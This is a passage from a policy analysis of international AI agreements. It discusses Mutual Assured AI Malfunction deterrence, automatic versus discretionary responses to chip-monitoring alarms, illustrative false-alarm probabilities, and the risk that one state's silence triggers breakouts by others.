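Some strategists think states will deter one another without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this expectation should deter every state from trying.

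Under the proposal's ladder of escalation, rivals would begin with espionage, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run. If those failed, they could openly attack power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centre. The three authors argue that states already have much of the ability to do this. They recommend that states make the ladder clear to each other and build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

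Critics question MAIM's comparison with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a rival may not know that an AI project is approaching a dangerous capability, or may disagree about where the danger begins. It then has to choose between attacking work that might have been harmless and waiting for certainty until it may be too late. The chip alarm would help because disabling the monitors on 100,000 chips is a much clearer trigger than an estimate of a secret model's capabilities. But the alarm exists only if states have first agreed to monitoring, and MAIM's appeal is that it does not depend on an agreement.

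Sabotage may also fail. Nuclear retaliation deters because a few surviving weapons can destroy cities, but a cyberattack might delay a training run by only a week, and the operators would then repair the damage and learn how the attackers got in. States could also spread their computing over more sites or put it underground, as Iran did with uranium enrichment at Fordow. Supporters of MAIM can answer that sabotage need not work perfectly if rivals can repeat it, since a project that keeps losing weeks may never gain a decisive lead. Nobody has tested this against a well-protected data centre, and the argument is weaker if a dangerous training run takes only days.

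The third objection concerns escalation. MAIM depends on rivals believing that a state would bomb facilities on a nuclear power's territory over a computer program. Rivals who doubt this will not be deterred by the threat, while those who believe it have a reason to strike first when they fear for their own data centres. An agreement would lower this risk by allowing questions and inspections before anyone considered force, but against a violator willing to ignore everything else, it would depend on much the same threats.

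### Automatic and discretionary responses

Governments hesitated for years over North Korea and Iran. An agreement could try to prevent such delays by specifying events that trigger set consequences without a further vote. A violator could not then hope for a divided Council to block the response, and the other parties would lose no time debating it.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained something close to this. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously violating the deal, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies could not block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China rejected the result. The mechanism still depended on a participant choosing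 to use it, and the Europeans waited for years before they did.

An alarm from chips could start such a process by itself. The danger is that some alarms will be false. Suppose that B is the loss a response would prevent if the violation is real, F is the harm it would do if the alarm is false, and p is the probability that the violation is real. The response is worth making when:

p × B > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (B + F)

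The figures here are invented, with B set at 100 for every response.

| Response | F | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | 1 | 1% |
| Suspending chip sales and services | 20 | 17% |
| Air strike | 400 | 80% |

In the earlier example of a state that seemed 1 per cent likely to defect, a week of silence raised that figure to 48 per cent. That would justify an inspection and a suspension of services but would be far too low to justify an attack. Refusing inspectors as well raised the figure to 95 per cent. For a more trusted state, the same behaviour raised it to only 64 per cent, still too low for an air strike. If the strike had only an even chance of working, B would fall to 50 and the other parties would need to be 89 per cent sure of a defection.

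This calculation is a reason to automate responses that do little damage and can be reversed, and to leave the use of force to human judgement. Daley's proposal fits this approach. He wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspended access to each other's markets. If inspectors find that a burned-out switch caused the alarm, a suspension can end the next day. The companies affected would still lose money, so the agreement might compensate them, which would also discourage careless accusations.

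False alarms would be common enough to affect which responses could be automatic. If ten states each had a 1 per cent chance per month of falling silent for a week for innocent reasons, there would be about twelve false alarms in a decade. Inspections could still be automatic at that rate. Automatic sanctions would probably lose political support after the second or third mistake, and an automatic attack would be indefensible after the first.

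The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, which deals with retaliation for cyberattacks, argues that better technology strengthens deterrence only if it makes the defender more willing to retaliate. Detecting more incidents without identifying their causes can make the defender less willing, because it becomes unsure whom to punish. Shortening reporting intervals for chips without improving the records that explain a gap would be a similar mistake, because the verifier would receive more alarms and governments would learn to ignore them.

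Someone might also cause an alarm on purpose. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed the danger that an accident, a false alarm or an act of mischief could start a nuclear war. A terrorist group or a hostile government might provoke sanctions against an innocent state by cutting a data centre's connection. This trick becomes more attractive as the automatic response becomes more severe.

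Short warning times make all of this harder. In the report's first timeline, the parties had 186 days of warning and needed 90 to respond, so they could investigate for three months before committing themselves. With 26 days of warning and a response that takes three weeks, they would have only five days to investigate. The pressure to act automatically is therefore strongest when the parties have the least time to find out whether the alarm is real. Locks that delay a violator are valuable partly because they give the other parties time to rule out a mistake.

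### When one state's silence sets off others

A false alarm could lead to a real breakout even if nobody retaliates. Suppose a storm disconnects a large data centre in one country. A rival cannot tell whether the disconnection is accidental and fears that waiting will leave it behind, so it disables the controls on its own chips as a precaution. When the first country reconnects, it sees that the rival has openly broken the controls and has good reason to do the same.

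The risk grows with the number of members. Suppose there are ten states, and an unexplained silence by one gives each of the other nine a 5 per cent chance of breaking its controls. The chance that at least one does so is 37 per cent, and with twelve such false alarms in a decade, the agreement would almost certainly fail. Even if each state's chance were only 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one real break within the decade would be 42 per cent. The numbers are invented and the example assumes that the states decide independently, but it shows that even slight nervousness can endanger a long agreement.

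Publicly announcing a suspected violation pressures the suspect, but it can also make things worse by signaling to every other member that the agreement may be failing. The draft's first step is an inquiry addressed to the suspect, the director-general and the Council, which allows some time for a quiet explanation. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to open in September 2026 could carry the same kind of message, although they did not design it for treaty violations.

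The parties could also make waiting less dangerous. A rival that knows it can restart quickly has less reason to restart at the first alarm. The agreement might let the rival prepare its code and data for a run, with its chips still locked, while inspectors visit the silent site.

If the inspectors are turned away, the rival could begin training with its monitors still connected. The verifier would raise the limit in its licences by a fixed amount, and everyone could see how far the run had gone and whether it stopped when the crisis ended. This would still break the pause, and it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the forbidden systems are too dangerous for any country to build. But it would leave the controls on the rival's chips intact, so the other members would not have to work out why a second country's monitors had stopped reporting.
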